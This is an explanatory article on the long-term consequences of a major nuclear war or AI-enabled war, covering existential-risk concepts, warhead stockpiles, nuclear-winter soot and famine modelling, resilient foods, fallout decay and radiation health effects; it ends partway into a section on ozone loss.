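# The lasting consequences of a large nuclear war or a war fought with AI-enabled weapons

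## What counts as a lasting consequence of a major war?

A major war causes harm over several timescales. Blast, fire and fighting kill within hours or months. Hunger, disease and the breakdown of trade can kill for years afterward. A few effects could outlast everyone who remembers the war: human extinction, the permanent loss of industry, or rule by a victor nobody can remove. Research on these longest-lasting effects draws on philosophy, climate science, history and security studies.

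A consequence of a war is lasting if, long afterwards, the world still differs from how it would have been without the war. Nobody can observe how the world would have been, which is one reason researchers rely more on models and arguments than on data. Under this definition, a consequence can be terrible without lasting long. For example, survivors may rebuild a ruined city within a generation, and its later history may then be much the same as if the war had not happened.

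### The vocabulary

A *global catastrophe* is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today. Neither world war killed that large a share. A nuclear war could do so if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests on several continents, and most of the dead could be in countries that no bomb had hit.

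An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. The clearest example from war is a nuclear winter (global cooling caused by soot that burning cities send into the stratosphere) so severe that nobody survives. Whether a war is an existential catastrophe depends on more than the number of deaths. A war that killed half of humanity might not be one if the survivors rebuilt, while a war with far fewer deaths could be one if it left a single brutal regime permanently in charge of the world.

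*Collapse* means a large and long-lasting loss of present civilisation's industrial, technical and political capacities, with many people still alive. A missile exchange that destroyed the ports, refineries, power grids and ministries of the northern hemisphere, and left the survivors farming by hand, would be a collapse. *Recovery* is the later return of industrial technology and large-scale organisation, whatever values come with it. If the survivors' great-grandchildren ran steel mills under a hereditary dictator, that would count as recovery. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a forum post that divides the future into stages, places a "time of perils" after the industrial stage and before any spread to other planets, so a society that had rebuilt its industry would still have to get through it.

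A *trajectory change* is a persistent change in how good the long-run future is, without extinction or permanent collapse. For instance, a war might permanently discredit democracy in every surviving power. *Lock-in* is a stronger condition in which nobody can displace a set of values, rulers or institutions for a very long time. The victor in a war between AI-equipped armies might achieve lock-in if its autonomous weapons and surveillance made both foreign attack and domestic revolt hopeless.

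Finally, a *risk factor* raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by some other route. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022) gives an example in which a single nuclear strike makes governments more suspicious of one another. This suspicion feeds an arms race in new technology, which lowers the chance that anyone develops very capable AI safely. The essay adds that a first strike could also weaken the taboo on nuclear weapons, or on violence generally, and lead to larger wars. These effects are plausible but speculative, and the essay itself holds that nobody can estimate how likely any of the steps is.

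### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the thinking about lasting harm goes back to a comparison in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to rank three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first and the second, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the second and the third was very much greater.

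His reason is that the aftermath differs. As the philosopher David Thorstad retells it in *High risk, low reward*, after a war that kills 99 percent of people, billions are dead and nations have collapsed, but humanity recovers over centuries. After a war that kills everyone, there is no recovery. Future generations never exist, and there is no more art, science or philosophy.

How much worse extinction is than a slow recovery depends mostly on how long humanity's future could be. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) expect the Sun to make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. If Earth has one billion years left and the survivors of Parfit's second war need 500 years to rebuild, the delay uses up one two-millionth of the time that extinction would forfeit.

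This ranking depends on caring about people who do not exist yet. Someone who counts only those now alive will see 99 percent of the loss in the first gap and 1 percent in the second. Baum and colleagues take no side, and list theories of both kinds. (Thorstad grants the value of future people for the sake of argument and still doubts that preventing extinction is worth an astronomical amount, since a species that faces high risk every century has a short expected future.)

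Parfit's comparison also depends on the assumption that survivors of the middle outcome recover and history then more or less resumes. If they never rebuild, most of the difference between the second and third outcomes disappears. They may also build a worse civilisation than the one that peace would have produced. If it lasted the same billion years but was 1 percent worse throughout, the loss would equal ten million years of the better future, or 20,000 times the loss from the 500-year delay.

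These numbers are invented, and the assumption that a 1 percent difference lasts a billion years is very strong. The damage may fade long before then, and a war might even leave some things better. But the calculation shows why the outcome of a war with survivors can be anywhere from close to peace to close to extinction. The outcome depends less on the death toll than on which effects last.

### Four routes from war to lasting harm

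Baum and colleagues plot some measure of civilisation against time and sort the possible future curves into four classes. In a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events do it great harm. A *technological transformation* puts it on a fundamentally different course, and an *astronomical* trajectory takes it beyond Earth. They doubt that the status quo can last into the distant future, and expect civilisation either to die out or to transform, perhaps fairly soon. One way a war could do lasting harm, then, is to divert civilisation from the course it would otherwise have taken.

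Their diagram of catastrophes shows possible paths after a single disaster. One line drops straight to zero. Another levels off at a low plateau, where people survive without agriculture or industry, and a third at a higher plateau, where they have agriculture but no industry. People on either plateau may stay there, recover, or die out in a later disaster. If they regain industry, they may go on to a technological transformation, as a civilisation that had escaped the disaster might. The authors assign no probabilities and warn that the curves are only illustrations. Two routes from war to lasting harm come directly from the diagram, and two more require some additions to it.

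The first lasting consequence is extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment humans inhabit, leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and overcome people's ability to learn and respond to cause it. Extinction could also happen slowly. Baum and colleagues describe small groups who survive for generations, on a remote island for example, and then die out because of a natural disaster, internal strife or the exhaustion of their resources.

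The second route is collapse without recovery, which corresponds to staying on one of the two plateaus. People might live there for a very long time, but the catastrophe is still existential because the loss is permanent. The lower plateau is also dangerous. Baum and colleagues think it unlikely that a small, isolated population could avoid a terminal disaster for thousands or millions of years, so the second route tends to lead eventually to the first.

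The third route is recovery into a worse world. The diagram can mislead here because its vertical axis is an unspecified measure of the total size of civilisation, so a rebuilt tyranny and a rebuilt free society of the same size would trace the same line. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that plots of averages or of inequality may look different, and that some trajectories could even be negative. Showing the third route requires plotting something other than size, such as how well people live or whether they can still remove bad rulers.

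The fourth route is a changed transition to advanced AI, which does not require a collapse. Baum and colleagues count AI among the technologies that might transform civilisation, and observe that a breakthrough could lead to either catastrophe or expansion. A war might influence which of these happens. It could speed up AI development or set it back by decades, put it under a different government's control, or make it a military secret. Even a war that killed comparatively few people could matter a great deal in this way if it came at the wrong moment. This route has the least evidence of the four, because no such transition has ever taken place.

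### Three different wars

"Major war" covers at least three cases that differ in size and in the routes they open.

The smallest such war is a regional nuclear war, with India and Pakistan as the standard example. Together they have about 360 warheads, under 4 percent of the world's usable stock. In a brief conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both governments took steps to avoid escalation. A regional nuclear war would leave most of the world's cities standing, but it would affect other countries through the climate, food supplies, and the precedent it set.

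A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would be on a much larger scale, since the two countries own about 83 percent of all usable warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The most numerous American warhead, the W76-1, has a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

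China might or might not take part in such an exchange, but it is gaining the means to react quickly. Kristensen and Korda report a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This warning could let China fire before the first warhead landed. Firing that early would protect China's *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, but would leave very little time to discover a false alarm.

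The third case is a great-power war fought with *AI-enabled weapons*. This term covers weapons and command systems in which AI finds targets, steers, coordinates, advises or decides, as well as weapons designed with the help of AI. Such a war could be fought without any nuclear explosions. The third and fourth routes matter most here, since the war might end in a decisive victory for one side, and both sides would be building AI as fast as they could. But the likely combatants all have nuclear arsenals, so the war could turn into the second case. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communication systems, and that it is currently assumed to be used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not for targeting or launch decisions. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to check.

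### Warheads, and the end of New START

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads need some preparation before they can be used. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the usable stockpile. Retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled.

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
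|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
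| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though SIPRI notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the US stockpile. France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads and stop publishing how many it has.

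New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with on-site verification. It lapsed in February 2026 without a successor. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that Moscow says it got no answer.

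The treaty's end also stopped the official declarations that outside estimates had relied on. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that Russia has about 1,596 warheads on its long-range missiles alone, slightly above the old ceiling, but there is no treaty declaration to check this against. The wider system is weakening too. In May, the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

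Diplomacy has picked up since but has not yet produced results. On 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Eight days later, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since New START expired. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no concrete agreement. China has long held that the other two should make substantial cuts before anyone asks it to accept limits. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that it could be a starting point but that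 there were no grounds to expect bilateral or trilateral negotiations soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

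## How cold and hungry would the world become after a nuclear war, and for how long?

In the most severe scenario in the recent literature, 4,400 warheads strike cities in the United States, Russia and five other countries. The explosions kill about 360 million people. Two years later, more than five billion have no food, most of them in countries that nobody attacked. That many people would go without food only if fires merged, soot rose above the rain, the sky stayed dark for years, and governments stopped trading food. Researchers mostly agree about how the climate would respond to a given amount of soot, but they disagree enormously about how much soot there would be.

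### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites wood, paper and plastic kilometres away. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and wrecking electrical equipment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes two forms these fires can take. In a *firestorm*, they merge under a single column of hot rising air that pulls in wind from every side. The fire stays in place and burns almost everything inside it, as in Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima. In a *conflagration*, wind drives a front of fire across the city, as in Tokyo during the Second World War.

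The height of the smoke matters more than the amount. The world's wildfires emit roughly 2 to 4 teragrams (Tg, millions of tonnes) of soot every year without freezing the planet, though that is nearly as much as the smallest regional war in these studies would produce. Most wildfire soot stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. Soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years while winds spread it around the globe, because the stratosphere lies above the weather and its air hardly mixes vertically. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes both rise.

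Xia and colleagues (2022), who made the best-known famine estimates, cite recent wildfires as some evidence that sunlight would lift smoke from a nuclear war higher into the stratosphere. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, rose further as sunlight heated it, and circled the world for months. That smoke contained between 0.006 and 0.02 Tg of soot, and their smallest war scenario has at least 250 times as much. Sunlight does lift smoke in this way, but nobody has observed it at anything like the scale of a war.

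With less sunlight, the land cools within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, and the summer monsoons weaken. Cold delays crops or damages them before they ripen. Countries that normally export food keep it for themselves, so importing countries can go hungry even where the local weather has barely changed.

### The soot calculation

The amount of soot that ends up high enough to matter is a product of four terms:

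*soot in the stratosphere = burned area × fuel burned per unit of area × share of that fuel turned to soot × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere*

The paper that introduced nuclear winter, by Turco and colleagues (1983), supplies a full set of numbers, which the National Academies list. In its main scenario, fires cover 230,000 square kilometres of city and suburb outside the centres. Each square metre there holds 30 kg of combustible material and half of it burns, which makes 3,450 Tg of burned fuel. The fires also cover 12,000 square kilometres of city centre, where each square metre holds 100 kg and all of it burns, for another 1,200 Tg. Burning stores of oil and gas add 300 Tg. Slightly under 1 percent of this fuel becomes soot, or about 46 Tg, and about 3.5 Tg of the soot reaches the stratosphere:

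*4,950 Tg × 0.93% × 7.6% ≈ 3.5 Tg*

Recent simulations of a war between the United States and Russia start from 150 Tg of soot, more than 40 times the 1983 estimate, although both arsenals have shrunk since then. Part of the increase comes from assuming that more of the burned fuel becomes soot. Toon and colleagues, whose soot estimates most of the recent simulations use, put that share at 2 percent in 2019. At that rate, 150 Tg of soot requires at least 7,500 Tg of fuel, 50 percent more than in the 1983 estimate. More fuel and more soot per kilogram together account for a factor of about three. The remaining factor of about 13 must come from a larger share of the soot reaching the stratosphere.

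A physical argument supports raising that share. Most of the smoke in the 1983 model began between 1 and 7 kilometres up, and later models showed that sunlight can heat smoke in the middle and upper troposphere enough to lift it higher. Still, the result depends mostly on this share, which nobody has measured for a burning city.

### What the climate and crop models show

Coupe and colleagues (2019) put 150 Tg of soot into two climate models, the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model and NASA Goddard Institute's ModelE. According to Jehn's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), a review for a United Nations scientific panel, the cooling begins within weeks, reaches both hemispheres and is deepest two to three years after the war. The two models gave nearly identical results. This agreement increases confidence in the climate physics, but it doesn't test whether a war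 would produce 150 Tg of soot, because that amount was an input to both models.

Xia and colleagues extended this work to food, using six amounts of soot from 5 to 150 Tg. The greatest cooling, averaged over the world's farmland, is 1.5 °C with 5 Tg and 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. That farmland also loses roughly three quarters of its sunlight in the 150 Tg case. The world was about 5 °C colder than now at the height of the last ice age, though that average includes the oceans, which cool less.

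The team ran the simulated weather through a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the ocean changes through a model of fisheries. The smallest war cuts the calories from those crops by 7 percent over the first five years, which would exceed any drop since records began in 1961. The loss reaches 50 percent with 47 Tg, and around 90 percent in the third and fourth years with 150 Tg. Fish decline less than crops, but wild sea fish supply only about half a percent of the world's calories.

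The team then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year:

| Soot | Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
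| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan. The study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the 16 Tg row and every row below it count as global catastrophes. In the last row, four in five people have no food.

The figures in the last column depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that countries don't trade food, that stored food runs out by the end of the first year, and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds animals. Within each country, as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The figures are the number of people left without this ration, which Xia and colleagues interpret as the number who could die.

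In the smallest war, the assumption about trade matters more than the weather. The same study finds that if trade stopped without a war, countries could feed only 94.8 percent of the world's people from their own harvests. That would leave about 350 million without food, more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg row, which is lower because people in that scenario eat some of the animals' grain. Trade matters much less in the 150 Tg case, because the world as a whole loses 71 to 81 percent of its food calories under every assumption about livestock and household food waste.

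The hunger is also uneven, and the combatants are not always the hungriest. In the 47 Tg war between India and Pakistan, the climate effects and the end of trade leave India with 18 percent fewer calories, compared with 82 percent fewer in China, 89 percent in Russia and 79 percent in the United States, because cooling harms crops more in countries that are already cool. These figures leave out the bomb damage in South Asia, where destroyed roads, ports and mills would probably matter more than the cold. Australia does comparatively well even with 150 Tg, since wheat would supply almost half of its calories without trade and the simulated wheat there is hardly harmed.

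The first few years are the worst. Severe effects on climate and food continue for more than five years. Temperatures over farmland stay below normal for more than ten, though by then the gap is much smaller. Harvests would probably return gradually toward normal over the second half of the first decade, if farmers still had seed, fuel and fertiliser. Few simulations show what happens later, because most stop after 15 to 20 years, according to Jehn. The oceans warm slowly and may stay cold for decades after the soot has gone.

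All of these figures rest on only one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and Xia and colleagues ran the climate model only once for each case above 5 Tg. They left out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and machinery, which would make the famine worse, as well as new crop varieties, greenhouses and unconventional foods, which would make it milder. The real totals could therefore be higher or lower than their estimates.

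### Why estimates of the soot differ so much

The main challenge came from Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They simulated in detail the fires from a war that hits 100 cities in India and Pakistan, and found far less soot high in the atmosphere than Toon and colleagues had assumed for the same scenario. They found less even though, as the National Academies explain, they assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, while Toon's team assumes that 2 percent of the fuel does. Their most intense fire, with no rubble to smother it, produced only 3.69 Tg of soot, counting soot at all altitudes. With realistic soot production, the effect on the climate would have been indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year variation.

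Robock, Toon and colleagues replied in 2019, complaining among other things that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code and so cannot reproduce the result. Jehn repeats this complaint. The Los Alamos team answered that Robock's group makes overly pessimistic assumptions. The disagreement involves four inputs that are either disputed or poorly known: fuel, firestorms, targets and rain.

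Fuel accounts for most of the gap. If all the carbon in the Los Alamos fires turned to soot and the total was 3.69 Tg, the fires burned between 4 and 8 Tg of material, depending on how much of it was carbon. Toon's fires have to burn 250 Tg to produce 5 Tg of soot if 2 percent of the fuel becomes soot. Toon's team estimated fuel at 11 tonnes per person, based on the total stock of burnable material in the developed world, and noted that other regions would need an adjustment. Even within Washington, DC, one study found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

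Hiroshima gives a rough check on both sides. One estimate puts its fuel load at 39 kg per square metre, and the firestorm there covered 11.65 square kilometres. For 100 fires of that size to make 5 Tg of soot at 2 percent, each square metre would have to burn about 215 kg. That is more than five times Hiroshima's load, and above the estimates for Hamburg too. At 11 tonnes per person it implies a district with nearly 20,000 people per square kilometre. Parts of large South Asian cities are that crowded, but a survey of homes in Kanpur, in northern India, in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kg of combustibles per square metre of floor. A neighbourhood of such homes would need about seven storeys on every square metre of ground, streets included. (Shops, warehouses and fuel depots would hold more.)

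The Los Alamos number, by contrast, looks low. If its fires also covered 11.65 square kilometres each, they burned only 3 to 7 kg of fuel per square metre, less than an ordinary American residential district contains. A hundred fires like Hiroshima's would produce about 0.35 Tg of soot before any losses to rain, at the 0.77 percent soot yield that one recent compilation recommends for burning buildings. Modern cities contain more plastic and more people than Hiroshima did in 1945, so the true figure could well be higher. But producing 5 Tg with 100 small weapons seems to require very dense targets and very sooty fires.

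Whether firestorms would form is also uncertain. The usual criteria, drawn from a handful of wartime fires, are at least 39 or 40 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a fire larger than 1.3 square kilometres. American cities average only 14 to 21 kg of fuel per square metre, although their centres hold more. Climate studies mostly assume that every warhead starts a firestorm, which the National Academies call unlikely. Toon's side replies that conflagrations also burn a lot of fuel and that wildfires without firestorms have put smoke directly into the stratosphere, so smoke from a burning city may darken the sky even without a firestorm.

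The targets in the war scenarios are also debatable. In the 47 Tg case, India and Pakistan explode 500 warheads over cities, more than they own. In the 150 Tg case, 4,400 warheads hit cities, more than the United States and Russia together have deployed, though both could bring more out of storage. Real war planners would aim many warheads at missile silos and other places with little to burn. But ministries, ports and command centres are often in cities, and hitting them would burn the city even if that was not the intention.

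Rain is the least understood of the four. Water vapour that condenses in a smoke plume releases heat, which helps the plume climb, but the resulting rain can wash out soot. Which effect is stronger depends on the shape of the soot particles and the oily compounds that coat them. The National Academies describe removal by rain as a major unknown, and most current models of rising plumes cannot represent it.

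### What the National Academies concluded in 2025

The National Academies published their review in June 2025. The committee began with classified work on the soot that nuclear fires emit, then reviewed the open literature on everything from ignition to famine. It did no modelling of its own, gave no probability that a nuclear winter would follow a war, and excluded radioactive fallout.

The National Academies judge that scientists can simulate the climate relatively well. They find much weaker understanding of what comes before the climate effects (which targets the combatants would choose and how cities would burn) and what comes after (how ecosystems, economies and governments would respond). Errors also build up from one step to the next. The committee concluded that the available data and models cannot give precise figures for the environmental or social results of any particular war.

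Some basic questions remain open. Researchers do not know how much burnable material cities in different countries contain, or whether collapsed buildings burn more slowly or just later. A second explosion nearby might put out the fires from the first, or it might feed them by breaking fuel lines. Nobody knows how much organic material would mix with the soot, which affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises. Most studies since the 1980s have left organic material out.

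The committee also thought many published scenarios assumed too large a war. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and suggested that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that, at the launch, the National Academies urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes". The main scientific recommendation was for separate teams to run the same scenario through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

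That recommendation matters because the field is small. A few researchers have produced most of the climate results, and many of the later papers on crops, oceans and trade reuse the same simulations, so their agreement provides much less confirmation than agreement among independent studies would. Jehn says published views on soot range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed", and he too wants other groups to repeat the simulations.

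Research in 2026 identified further consequences of nuclear war but did not settle the soot question. Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues (2026) estimated how deep the ground would freeze in a nuclear winter and found that frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere, a danger that earlier studies had missed. The United Nations has appointed an independent panel to reassess the effects of nuclear war. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel's work as still in progress in November.

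### How far adaptation could lower the death toll

People would start adapting before the second year. After the eruption of Tambora in 1815 brought a "year without a summer", farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed, and families ate fish they had previously refused. It is unclear how much such responses could help against a shock many times larger.

Sharing food would help a great deal in the smaller wars. Xia and colleagues calculated that if the world divided its food equally, there would be enough for everyone with 5 Tg, even if people changed nothing else. With 16 Tg, there would be enough if households also halved their waste. With 27 Tg, everyone could survive if they wasted nothing, and with 47 Tg they could survive if they also ate all the crops that now feed animals. On these numbers, the 2.5 billion people without food in the worst war between India and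 Pakistan would go hungry as much because of poor distribution as because of failed harvests. Perfect sharing is unrealistic, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world grew plenty of food.

With 150 Tg, sharing alone cannot work, and survival would depend on new sources of food. Stopping all household waste saves only about 260 million people in that scenario. Researchers have proposed several larger measures, which they call *resilient foods*:

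- Farmers could move hardy crops into warmer regions where tender crops would now fail.
- Coastal countries could grow seaweed, which needs little light.
- Simple greenhouses could keep some warmth around crops in places that have become slightly too cold.
- Factories could grow microbes on methane or hydrogen in tanks and harvest them as protein, with no sunlight involved.
- Paper mills and breweries could switch to making sugar from plant fibre.

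Rationing would allow more time for all of this. Jehn cites an estimate that the world stores about nine months of food, so a government that cut consumption early could save part of its stock for the second year, when the worst shortages begin in the models.

The most optimistic result comes from Rivers and colleagues (2024), who modelled continued trade together with fast, large-scale adaptation. They concluded that these measures could prevent many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them, even in a severe nuclear winter. Xia's estimate of 5.3 billion deaths is for similar darkness. The two results could differ by most of the human population because the researchers made different assumptions about how people would respond.

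Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because Xia's assumes almost no adaptation and a total halt to trade, while Rivers's assumes that governments cooperate effectively within months of the worst war in history. A country that had been attacked would have little industry left to build protein factories. Even elsewhere, farms would run short of imported fertiliser and pesticides. By one estimate, this shortage could cut production by up to 70 percent, and part of that loss would add to the losses from cold. People in low-income countries would remain malnourished without trade and aid. Export bans also spread easily. In the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments responded to one another's restrictions with their own, over a disturbance far smaller than a nuclear war would cause.

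Nobody has tested these measures under realistic conditions either. The research so far is mainly modelling and early surveys of what might work. Even the harvest losses are extrapolations, because crop models are not calibrated for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that studies resilient foods, have begun growing plants in chambers that imitate that light. In February 2026 they had not finished, and pilot trials in open fields had yet to follow. Jehn wrote his review with extensive help from ALLFED, which has an obvious interest in presenting such foods as promising. He argues that physics and current technology would allow enough food for everyone, but he acknowledges that there are no clear plans for keeping trade and cooperation going after a nuclear war.

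## Which damage to health and the environment would last for decades or longer?

Harvests would probably recover within about a decade of even a severe nuclear winter, but some other damage would last much longer. The table lists the main physical effects from shortest to longest lasting. Its last column shows which effects require a lot of soot in the stratosphere, because estimates of the amount of soot vary widely.

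| Effect | Worst period | How long it lasts | Depends on soot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fallout | First two days | Weeks | No |
| Ozone loss | Ultraviolet peaks in year 2 after a small war, years 8–9 after a large one | 10 to 15 years | Yes |
| Damage to fisheries and ecosystems | First decade | Decades in cold seas | Mostly |
| Cancers in survivors | From a few years after exposure into old age | The lifetime of the people exposed | Only the skin cancers |
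| Caesium-137 and strontium-90 | First decades | Over a century in the worst places | No |
| Ocean and sea-ice change | First decade | Decades at the surface, probably centuries at depth and in the Arctic | Yes |

### Fallout

When a nuclear weapon explodes near the ground, the fireball lifts soil and rubble, which mix with the radioactive remains of the bomb. According to the National Academies, highly radioactive debris falls nearby within 24 hours, while smaller particles produce longer-lasting global fallout. A weapon that explodes high above a city produces much less local fallout. The amounts of fallout and soot therefore depend on the targets. Strikes on buried missile silos would burn little, and so produce little soot, but would contaminate a great deal of land downwind.

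Fresh fallout contains hundreds of radioactive isotopes, most of which decay within hours or days, so the radiation is intense at first and then drops steeply. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, reaching a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks.

Shelter matters most in the first days after a nuclear explosion. If the dose rate is 2 gray per hour (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation) one hour after the explosion, someone who stays outdoors from then on absorbs about 4.7 gray by the end of the first day and 6.9 gray by the end of the second week. A dose of around 4 gray over a short time kills about half of people who get no medical care. The rest of the first year adds only about 1.5 gray, and the body can repair some of the damage when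 the dose arrives that slowly. A cellar that blocks 90% of the radiation would cut the two-week dose to 0.7 gray, which would kill few people in the short term.

The isotopes that remain are the slow ones, mainly caesium-137 and strontium-90. Caesium behaves chemically like potassium, so crops take it up from the soil and it spreads through the muscles of whoever eats them. It also irradiates people from the ground. Strontium behaves like calcium and settles in bones. Both have half-lives of about 30 years, so the share of the original caesium left after *t* years is:

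*share left = (1/2)^(t/30)*

Half of the caesium would remain after 30 years, 25 percent after 60 and 12.5 percent after 90. A field with twice the safe level would therefore become usable after 30 years by decay alone, and a field with eight times the safe level after about 90. It might happen sooner, since rain carries some caesium deeper into the soil and farmers can plough it under.

Fish populations can apparently survive in lakes too contaminated for people to fish in. *A review of the impact on the ecosystem after ionizing irradiation* describes a survey of 304 roach and perch from seven lakes in Belarus and Ukraine with varying contamination from Chernobyl. The contamination did not affect their general health, but perch from the most contaminated lakes matured sexually later than normal. Perch eat other fish and so accumulate more caesium, which may explain why they did worse than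 roach.

### Cancer among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The best evidence on radiation's lifelong effects on people comes from the Life Span Study, which the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a joint Japanese and American institute, runs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It has followed about 120,000 people since 1950. Roughly 94,000 were in the cities when the bombs exploded, and the rest were residents who were away. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where they had been and what had shielded them. They tracked deaths and new cancers and compared people who had received high and low doses.

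Leukaemia was the first cancer to increase among survivors of the atomic bombings. The excess peaked within about ten years and was greatest among people exposed as children. Other cancers increased later, and the added risk has persisted into old age. By 2009, researchers had counted about 22,500 solid cancers (those that form tumours) among about 105,000 people with known doses, and they attributed about 1,000 of these cancers to radiation from the bombs. The proportion is small because most survivors received low doses. For people who received 1 gray at age 30, the rate of solid cancer at age 70 was nearly 50% higher than it would have been without exposure.

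The foundation also followed about 77,000 children whom survivors conceived after the bombings. It has found no clear increase in their cancers, death rates or chromosome abnormalities. A 2021 reanalysis found somewhat more malformations and deaths around birth among children whose parents had received higher doses, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and post-war poverty could explain some of the pattern. Radiation causes inherited mutations in laboratory animals, so the effect in humans is probably small rather than absent. Children who were already in the womb in August 1945 fared much worse. Some had small heads and severe intellectual disability, most often if they were exposed 8 to 15 weeks after conception.

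These results may not apply fully to a larger war. The study began five years after the bombings, so it missed the earliest cancers and everyone who had already died. It also mostly measures the effects of a single flash of radiation, because both bombs exploded high in the air and left little local fallout. People who farmed contaminated land would receive small doses for decades, and a given total dose probably does somewhat less harm when it is spread out. Still, the children's results are strong evidence against the idea that a nuclear war would leave a genetically damaged population.

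### Ozone loss and skin cancer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs about 90 percent of UV-B, the ultraviolet light most responsible for sunburn and skin cancer. A nuclear war would destroy ozone in two main ways. Sun-warmed soot would heat the stratosphere and speed up the reactions that break ozone down, and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would destroy more of it. But soot also blocks ultraviolet light, so the amount reaching the ground would depend on whether the soot clears before the ozone recovers.

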